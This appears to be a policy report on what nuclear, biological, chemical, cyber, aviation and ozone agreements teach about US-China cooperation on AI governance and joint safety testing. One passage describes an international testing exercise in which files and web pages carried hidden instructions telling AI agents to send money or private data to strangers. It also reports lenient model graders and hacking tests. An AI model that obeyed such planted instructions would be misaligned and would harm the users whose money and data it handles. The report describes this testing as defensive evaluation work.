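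American and Chinese scientists began cooperating on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, according to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to all these fields and was eager to learn. Contacts between the weapons laboratories started only in the 1990s and collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but rivalry has since derailed the official work there, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

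Trust between scientists is difficult to separate from relations between their governments with only four cases, all of them decisions by one government. In the 1990s Washington was on good terms with Moscow and on worse terms with Beijing, and that alone could explain the difference. The Soviet case is harder to explain that way, because the Americans shared the idea within months of the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that simple safety knowledge can pass between bitter enemies, even if Ding is wrong about complicated knowledge.

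### Did the agreements or the bombs keep the peace?

The absence of direct war between the superpowers is poor evidence that arms control kept the peace. They also avoided war between 1949 and 1962, when they had almost no nuclear agreements, and fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for peace both then and later. Deterrence is a much worse explanation for the end of atmospheric tests or the destruction of 2,692 missiles, since each side could have deterred the other without taking either step.

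The National Institute for Public Policy argues that hostile political goals, rather than agreements, determine how rivals arm themselves. The largest reductions partly support this. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, and most of the decline came after the Cold War. Some of it followed promises that George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev made in 1991 without a treaty or inspections. Better relations made deep cuts possible, and when relations worsened, Russia stopped the inspections that might have reassured the Americans.

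But the hotline, the partial test ban and the rules for ships outlasted the Soviet Union, while the limits on missiles and missile defences are gone. The agreements that lasted mostly required little of either side and did not depend on keeping two arsenals in balance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an exception, because it requires a great deal and has lasted more than half a century, but powerful states had strong reasons to hold it together. There are too few cases to call this more than a tendency, but it is evidence against the view that agreements are worthless whenever political relations worsen.

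### What carries over to AI

Nuclear negotiators had several advantages that AI negotiators lack, including being able to count the weapons they were limiting. A missile is in one place, and once soldiers have cut it up, it is gone. AI has no equivalent yet to the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty. Satellites can find large data centres, but a trained model is a file, and an inspector who watches an engineer delete one copy cannot know whether others exist.

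Bombs also need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and have few other uses. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, because so few factories can produce them. But chips have many civilian uses, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each one. This is a problem for any proposal to copy the IAEA, because eight kilograms of plutonium will still be about enough for a bomb in ten years, but nobody knows how many chips a dangerous model will need by then.

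Governments owned the missiles they were negotiating about, so a president could order the air force to let inspectors in. To promise the same access to frontier models, a government would first have to pass laws or write contracts that bind private companies. AI models also change faster than missiles did. The INF talks took six years, and the missiles were much the same at the end. AI developers would replace their models many times in six years, so a limit that made sense at the start might cover nothing important by the time it was signed.

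Whether a country accepts limits also depends on the balance of power. The Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1946, when it was behind, and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up. China gives a similar reason for staying out of nuclear limits today. If China reasons the same way about AI, it will resist a cap as long as the American lead is large.

The agreements that did not depend on counting weapons are much easier to copy for AI. A hotline works for a runaway AI agent as well as for a stray aircraft, provided that the person who answers can reach the company responsible. Negotiators can follow the test ban and promise only what each side can check from outside. Simple safety methods can be shared, as the first locks on nuclear weapons were. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of those locks to suggest that incident reporting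 and risk management may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work, which could also make Chinese AI more capable. American and Chinese engineers could review the year's accidents in private, at yearly meetings like those between naval officers, without their governments first agreeing on how powerful a model either country may build.

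## What do the biological, chemical and cyber agreements show?

Governments have also tried to limit technologies that resemble AI more closely than missiles do. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, private companies own most chemical plants, and hackers need little more than computers and an office. The main agreements in these fields are the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

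| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Commercial hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | Developing, making or keeping them | Developing, making, keeping or using them | State-backed theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage |
| Who could check | No inspectors, only national intelligence | An international inspectorate | Intelligence agencies and private security firms |
| Who cheated | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Syria, and Russia according to Britain | China, according to the United States and Britain |
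| What happened then | Private pressure, a confession in 1992 and a few visits | Investigations, air strikes and the loss of Syria's vote | Criminal charges and tariffs |

### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty bans any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. This wording covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972, but it makes compliance depend on purpose, which an inspector can't determine by testing a sample.

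The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory and Western governments doubted that inspectors could find a hidden programme. The United States also thought it had little to lose. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in November 1969, because his advisers considered them unpredictable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

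Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Outsiders had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and no outside investigators could go and check. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

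By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had exposed the programme after fleeing to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States raised his account privately with Gorbachev, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to further visits, but these never reached Russia's military laboratories and stopped within a few years. Even after Yeltsin's admission, outsiders could not confirm that all the work had ended.

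More than 14 years passed between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that can hide its cheating for 14 years gains by cheating unless it values each year at 95% or more of the year before, and few governments are that patient.

Suspicion may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were hiding a similar programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. This is one man's account, given after he had moved to the United States. If his colleagues believed the same, inspections in the United States might have weakened the Soviet argument for cheating.

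### Why the inspection protocol collapsed

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their main biodefence sites and other relevant laboratories. Inspectors could have visited a random selection of these and investigated suspicious sites or outbreaks.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no rewording could save it. American officials argued that a cheating country could work in an undeclared laboratory, while honest countries would expose their biodefence work and their companies' secrets. The American drug industry opposed random visits because they could reveal company secrets. Russian experts had already visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under the agreement that let Western experts into Biopreparat.

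The point about hidden laboratories is strong, because a weapons programme can start with a small culture that staff can destroy within hours. Supporters replied that inspections could make a programme on the Soviet scale much riskier without catching every cheat. Inspections could also have raised awkward questions about biodefence work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called the project defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

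Russia, China and Iran also had objections to the text, but they no longer had to press them once the United States had rejected it. Members made little progress on verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, officials counted 93.5% of its draft report as formally or informally agreed, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

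Agreement is further off than that figure suggests. On the first day of the session, delegates reopened paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks, and even the formally agreed ones lapse if the whole report fails. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block agreement. The United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

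An agreement in December would still not create inspectors. According to CBW Events, the draft would set up one body to review new science, another to help countries cooperate, and a group to discuss verification. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports of AI designing viruses not found in nature as a reason to hurry. Members last had an inspection plan to vote on 25 years ago.

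### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals by risk. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no peaceful use and face the tightest limits. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now commonly used to make plastics, so companies may make it in bulk if they report it.

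Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, watched governments destroy their stockpiles. They also make routine visits to civilian plants, with two to five days' notice. There they compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and they may take samples.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other government can't refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors must get access within 108 hours of arriving in the country, but their hosts can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and offer a random selection of rooms. These rules are meant to solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, of showing enough to expose cheating without giving away other secrets.

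No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to accuse another state openly, might reveal how it got its information, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Any evidence might be gone after 108 hours. Because these inspections have never been used, it is unclear whether the threat of one deters cheating or governments simply don't take it seriously.

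Chemical companies helped design the routine inspections. American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections before the treaty existed. The companies wanted to repair their reputation after Iraq had used ingredients from Western suppliers to make poison gas. They also had money at stake, because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. The American trade association warned the Senate in 1997 that staying out of the treaty could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports.

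The drug companies had no similar reason to accept the biological protocol, and they had more trade secrets to protect. A chemical inspector mainly needs to know which substances a plant handles, and a company can disclose that without revealing its reaction temperatures or catalysts. A drug company's secret may be the microbe itself. An AI developer is in the drug company's position if inspectors want to examine its model's weights, but closer to the chemical company's if they only want to know how many chips it runs.

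### What the chemical treaty achieved

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last of the 72,304 tonnes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Russia had finished in 2017. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, mostly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive.

Some of this would probably have happened without the treaty. The US Congress had ordered the army to destroy its old stocks in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tonnes each. Neither country valued chemical weapons much by then, because soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack and both countries had nuclear weapons. As Downs and colleagues would expect, this made a ban easier to agree on. The treaty still required both countries to go from 5,000 tonnes to zero and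 prove it to foreign inspectors.

Syria valued its chemical weapons more. It joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed and destroyed. But it kept some weapons and continued to attack its own people with sarin and chlorine. Syria did not have to declare ordinary supplies of chlorine because it is also used to purify drinking water, but using it as a weapon broke the treaty.

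International investigators concluded that the Syrian government carried out a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council. In 2018, the members of the chemical treaty bypassed the veto by giving the OPCW the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018.

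Syria became properly open about its chemical weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Its new government destroyed another 42 munitions in August 2026 and has regained its rights under the treaty, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. These munitions show that governments may have had more than the 72,304 tonnes they declared. Britain accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018, the year after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the treaty.

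### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also promised a hotline and a high-level dialogue, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Neither side could inspect the other's computers, but the dialogue would, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, review how quickly each side answered the other's requests for help.

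The Obama-Xi hacking pledge did not cover ordinary spying. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* describes attacks on private defence contractors as the pledge's "gray area". A stolen design for a navigation system might help an air force, a manufacturer or both, and the victim can't see who receives it.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, is the most detailed public count of what happened next. It covers early 2013 to mid-2016 and includes 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's investigations and the customer networks it protected, so the count missed victims who were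 not customers and intruders whom nobody noticed.

FireEye also charted active compromises month by month, and published readings of that chart differ:

- MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak at just over 70 in September 2013, falling to 10 by early September 2015, before the pledge.
- FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.
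- Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, give 60 in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

The readings give different peaks, but all show a fall of more than 80%. The monthly figures include ongoing break-ins as well as new ones. A total of 262 over 40 months averages fewer than seven new break-ins a month, so a month with 70 must include many that had begun earlier. Some of the fall therefore came from hackers leaving networks they had already broken into, or from victims forcing them out.

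The evidence that Chinese hacking fell is fairly convincing. FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall, since its executives blamed it when they cut about 10% of the company's staff in August 2016. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported less Chinese hacking that year, according to MIT Technology Review.

### Why did the intrusions fall?

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. American pressure might have. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, just before the decline began. In the summer of 2015, news reports said Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and officials. According to Segal and Laskai, Beijing sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before the threat could spoil Xi's first summit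 in Washington. FireEye saw a further drop before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity.

Xi was also reorganising the army, and some analysts think hacking fell because this disrupted the hackers' work. But the army moved its cyber units into a new force on 31 December 2015, when most of the fall had already happened. His campaign against corruption is a more plausible cause, because it began earlier and some military hackers may have been stealing secrets for companies on the side. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army.

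The hackers may also have become harder to detect, which would look the same in FireEye's data as if they had stopped. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service.

As Chinese groups' attacks on American companies fell, security companies saw more of their attacks on Russia, Japan and South Korea, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Neither upheaval in China's army nor greater stealth explains that increase. It suggests a deliberate choice of targets, although many of the new targets were political or military, which the pledge did not protect. The pledge probably recorded a change that American threats and Xi's own plans were already bringing about.

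If the United States is right, the restraint did not last. A presidential memorandum of March 2018 ordered action on tariffs and stated that China supported theft from American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018). That November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. China said the accusation had no factual basis. Joyce's statement that attacks had fallen is some evidence that they had not just become better hidden, because the NSA can see much more than one security company can.

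A month later, the United States charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' data. The hackers allegedly reached clients in at least a dozen countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*. Britain also accused China of breaking the pledge it had made to Britain, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). In May 2024, the US trade office, USTR, said China had become "more aggressive" in cybertheft. These claims come from governments in a dispute with China, but private security companies had also reported new attacks.

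### What separates the cases

Inspection made cheating smaller and easier to prove, but did not prevent it. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Syria hid far less under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and investigators were able to identify it as responsible for the Khan Shaykhun chemical attack within months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a superpower with closed cities can hide more than a small country in a civil war.

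Governments could get inspectors into private buildings only with industry support. Chemical companies gave that support more from commercial interest than goodwill, because they stood to lose exports if their governments stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty. AI developers face no such loss today. Governments could create a similar incentive by buying AI services only from companies that accept inspection.

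A weapon's military value also matters, but rivals may judge it differently. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were nearly useless at about the time Soviet leaders decided to build an industry around them. American officials who assumed Moscow shared their view had little reason to look for a secret programme. The problem is worse for AI, because Washington and Beijing both openly consider it militarily valuable.

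Threats brought quick results twice. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons within a year of the American threat to bomb it, and China made its pledge within weeks of reports about sanctions. In both cases the threatened government could avoid the penalty by agreeing. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on China and restricting its investments for several other reasons, and Segal and Laskai think Chinese officials may have decided that they gained little by keeping the pledge. American chip controls are likewise already in force, so they give Beijing a reason to accept limits on AI only if Washington is willing to relax them in return.

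## Can rival systems share standards, tests and safety research?

Weapons treaties require governments to give something up, but rivals have also agreed on rules for products they all wanted to keep using, such as airliners and refrigerators. Most commercial AI is more like these products than like nerve gas, so it is useful to understand why those agreements lasted.

### Airliners and refrigerators

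The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes minimum safety standards for flying. A member must accept another member's certificates for aircraft and pilots if they meet those standards, and may refuse them if they don't. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, two years after Aeroflot and Pan Am began flying between Moscow and New York.

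Cooperation on air safety continued even after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO investigated, and the next year its members voted to add a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight to the Chicago Convention. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed on direct links between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific.

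For decades nobody checked systematically whether governments applied the standards. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign regulators supervised their airlines properly. Airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. ICAO started compulsory audits of its members in 1999. When the FAA downgraded India in January 2014, India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. Regulators can also withdraw their acceptance of a foreign certificate. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

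The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with a plan to halve the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 they set up a fund for poorer members, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The early cuts may owe little to the treaty, but the money and the trade limits help explain why countries that had stayed out later joined.

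The ozone treaty also had an unusual advantage, because outsiders could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. A year later they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from South Korea and Japan. China acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Air measurements would not reveal a secret AI training run.

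| Lever | Does AI have an equivalent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing entry | Yes: the EU can keep unlawful AI products off its market, and China decides which public chatbots may operate | American and Chinese companies can grow large without the other's market, and anyone can download an open model |
| Outside audits | Partly: auditors certify companies' management procedures | No international auditor examines frontier models |
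| Available substitutes | Partly: a developer can replace an unsafe feature | Nothing replaces general capability |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Partly: the United States controls advanced chips | The controls apply to China whatever its safety rules, so better rules bring it no relief |
| A fund for poorer members | Possibly: rich countries could pay for testing and training elsewhere | Neither leading power needs the money |

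Governments also have different interests in AI than in aviation. No government wants its airliners to crash, but an intelligence service may want a model that can break into foreign networks. Aviation is therefore a better guide to AI rules on ordinary product faults than to rules on hacking or weapons.

### From shared words to shared limits

A shared vocabulary is the shallowest form of interoperability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required without failure. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that China's industry ministry and a think tank linked to it use the word in much the same way. A common definition prevents some misunderstandings, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make a system reliable.

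Officials can go further and draw up a table, often called a crosswalk, that matches each requirement in one framework with the nearest one in another. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that make or use AI, covers much the same content under different headings. Under "map", for example, NIST asks a company to work out whom a system might affect, and the ISO standard requires an impact assessment. A company can use many of the same records for both. An outside auditor can certify a company against the ISO standard, but NIST offers no certificate. Neither document sets a maximum error rate or a limit on a model's hacking ability, so a good crosswalk can show that a company has a procedure but not that its model is safe.

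Europe's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and keep records, so a lot of this work helps them comply with the Act. But the Act is a law to protect people's health, safety and rights, and an ISO certificate does not prove that a company has complied with it. European standards bodies have been writing separate standards for showing compliance.

Mapping Chinese rules onto the others is harder. Under China's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI services, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions and refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The requirements on discrimination and reliability have rough counterparts in American and European documents. But the first group of risks on the Chinese list is content that violates "core socialist values", which has no counterpart in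 the NIST framework. A model could pass the Chinese test because it is politically obedient, and a European regulator would learn nothing useful from that result.

Mutual recognition means each regulator keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests or inspections. Establishing it can be slow, even between allies. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA, the American drug regulator, did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until July 2019. The United States and China start with less trust and have no comparable history of visiting each other's AI laboratories.

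If two countries share a threshold, the same result leads to the same action in both. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. A general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been over the European threshold but under the American one, so the two governments could have agreed on how much compute it used and still treated it differently. Compute thresholds are easy to compare, but a threshold for dangerous abilities would require tests that give the same answer in both countries.

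### Different rules, same result

Regulators can sometimes avoid much of this work by judging a foreign rule by its result, as with the EU and Singapore. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, calls this functional equivalence and applies it to the transparency rules of four international groups. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States and China, stresses that humans should authorise an AI system before it is used. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on agreed principles. Turbov argues that all four approaches let people challenge decisions.

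Someone who learns that a computer rejected her loan application may not be able to get the decision changed. A regulator would need to know how many people challenged decisions in each system, how many succeeded and how long the challenges took.

Data protection shows how equivalence can break down. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to its own. Its highest court struck down such arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American law gave intelligence agencies too much access to the data, even if companies' privacy rules looked equivalent. An American regulator would face the same difficulty in deciding whether a Chinese safety institute was free to fail an important Chinese model.

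### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) tries to make tests comparable. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026), the British member, lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

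The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in late 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. They gave it school mathematics problems that should have been easy for it, along with eight worked examples, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they allowed for its reasoning (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

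Three countries gave the same model a reading test and got different scores, which debugging could not reconcile. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent longer improving its instructions and got 82.7. All three scores were correct, but each measured the model's performance with a different amount of help.

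The second test compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The network published its third test in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part. The United States was not among them, although one set of hacking tasks ran on American code. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of tests.

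One group covered fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger. A large closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and a smaller open one in about 23%.

Two other models graded the agents, and human reviewers disagreed with their grades in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The model graders usually erred by being too lenient. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the reviewers marked it as a failure, but some model graders marked it as a pass. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about what was harmful, such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's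 identity.

Canadian reviewers found a more worrying problem in Farsi, where agents resisted hidden instructions better than in English, apparently because they were worse at following the instructions and operating the tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

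In the other group of tests, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten tries at each. On the easier set, each model had mixed results on roughly half of the exercises, solving them on some tries but not on others. Faults in the test machines, such as missing files, appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The written report is also inconsistent about which model got worse when testers made its answers more random, with one model named in the detailed results and the other in the summary.

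These exercises are good evidence that institutes can reconcile their results if they share code and transcripts, but weak evidence that rivals could do the same, because the participants were on friendly terms and the tasks involved few secrets. The network has since published NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests of language models.

Chinese institutes could follow that guide, but none helped write it. The third exercise tested agents in Mandarin, yet no Chinese institute took part. Joining the network would not end national rivalry. CAISI (2026), the American member, says it will use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as good measurement. In September 2025 it published its own evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek and concluded that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The conclusion may be right, but Beijing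 has little reason to accept a test that a competitor designed, ran and publicised alone.

### When could one institute accept another's result?

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 30% of 40 hacking tasks. They both test a model that has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one try. The figures are invented, but they show what the institutes would have to match:

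- They need the same 40 tasks, on machines that work. If files are missing for eight tasks in Beijing, the best possible score there may be 80%.
- They need to make the same effort. If the Americans allow one try, they will find that the model solves about 10% of the tasks. If the Chinese allow ten tries and count any success, they will get about 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. One institute will clear the model and the other won't, although neither has made a mistake.
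- They need the same scoring. Both have to decide whether breaking into a computer counts if the model then fails to find the file it was looking for, and whether a person or another model makes that decision.
- They need a rule for results close to the threshold. With one try per task, a model whose true success rate is 30% would score between about 16% and 44% in most tests of 40 tasks, through luck alone. The institutes could add more tasks, or treat any score above 20% as a reason for caution.

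Ten tries is the better choice for this purpose, since an attacker can easily try again after failing. One try would be more informative for a customer who wants to know how often a model repairs software correctly. The two institutes would also need to know that they had tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards on.

Even if they matched all of this, each could still suspect the other of inventing the result. They could reduce the suspicion by exchanging full transcripts and repeating a few randomly chosen tasks. Neither would agree to that for a secret military model, so the problem would then be how to verify the result.

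### Which safety research could rivals share?

American researchers already work with Chinese colleagues on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as their most frequent foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. To identify the least dangerous kinds of joint work for rivals, Bucknall and colleagues consider whether cooperation in each of four areas might advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

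| Area of research | Example | Why a rival might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Engineers may reveal weaknesses in their chips, or hide a flaw that helps a cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side may favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | The same equipment can help to build stronger models |
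| Evaluations | A test of hacking or weapons knowledge | The questions and prompting methods may themselves be sensitive |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. For verification, they suggest that rivals develop tools in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. For evaluations, they suggest working on subjects that are not sensitive, such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers. They based the ranking on expert judgement rather than measurement, and did not try to compare the benefits of each area.

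Weighing the benefits as well as the risks could change this ranking. Writing down common protocols is safe largely because the parties mostly record what they already know, but for the same reason it may change little. Governments would learn more from a joint test of dangerous abilities, but they would also risk more. A common definition of an AI incident seems to offer the most benefit for its risk, because it requires no access to models and any channel for reporting incidents would need one anyway. Without a shared definition, one government might report every successful attack on a chatbot's filters while the other reported only incidents in which someone died.

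### Do similar words mean agreement?

If Washington and Beijing already worry about the same things, common standards should be easier to write. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared concerns by reading 44 documents line by line in the original languages, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They collected the documents in April 2024 and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers separately rated the overlap on each subject, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

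They found strong overlap on telling users how a system works, making it reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and experts. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on data or computing power. Agreement was strongest on aims that require little of a government, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

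The moderate category includes some large differences. In American documents, the question was whether AI would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than an internet search would. A Chinese state-linked test classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to print a forbidden recipe, but fail the American one by helping a chemist with each step separately. Both governments could sign a statement against "chemical risks from AI" without noticing that they test for different things.

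The findings are also dated, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump has revoked. The researchers expect some continuity between administrations, particularly on standards and national security. Still, their study is better evidence of what officials could usefully discuss than of what the two governments agree on now.

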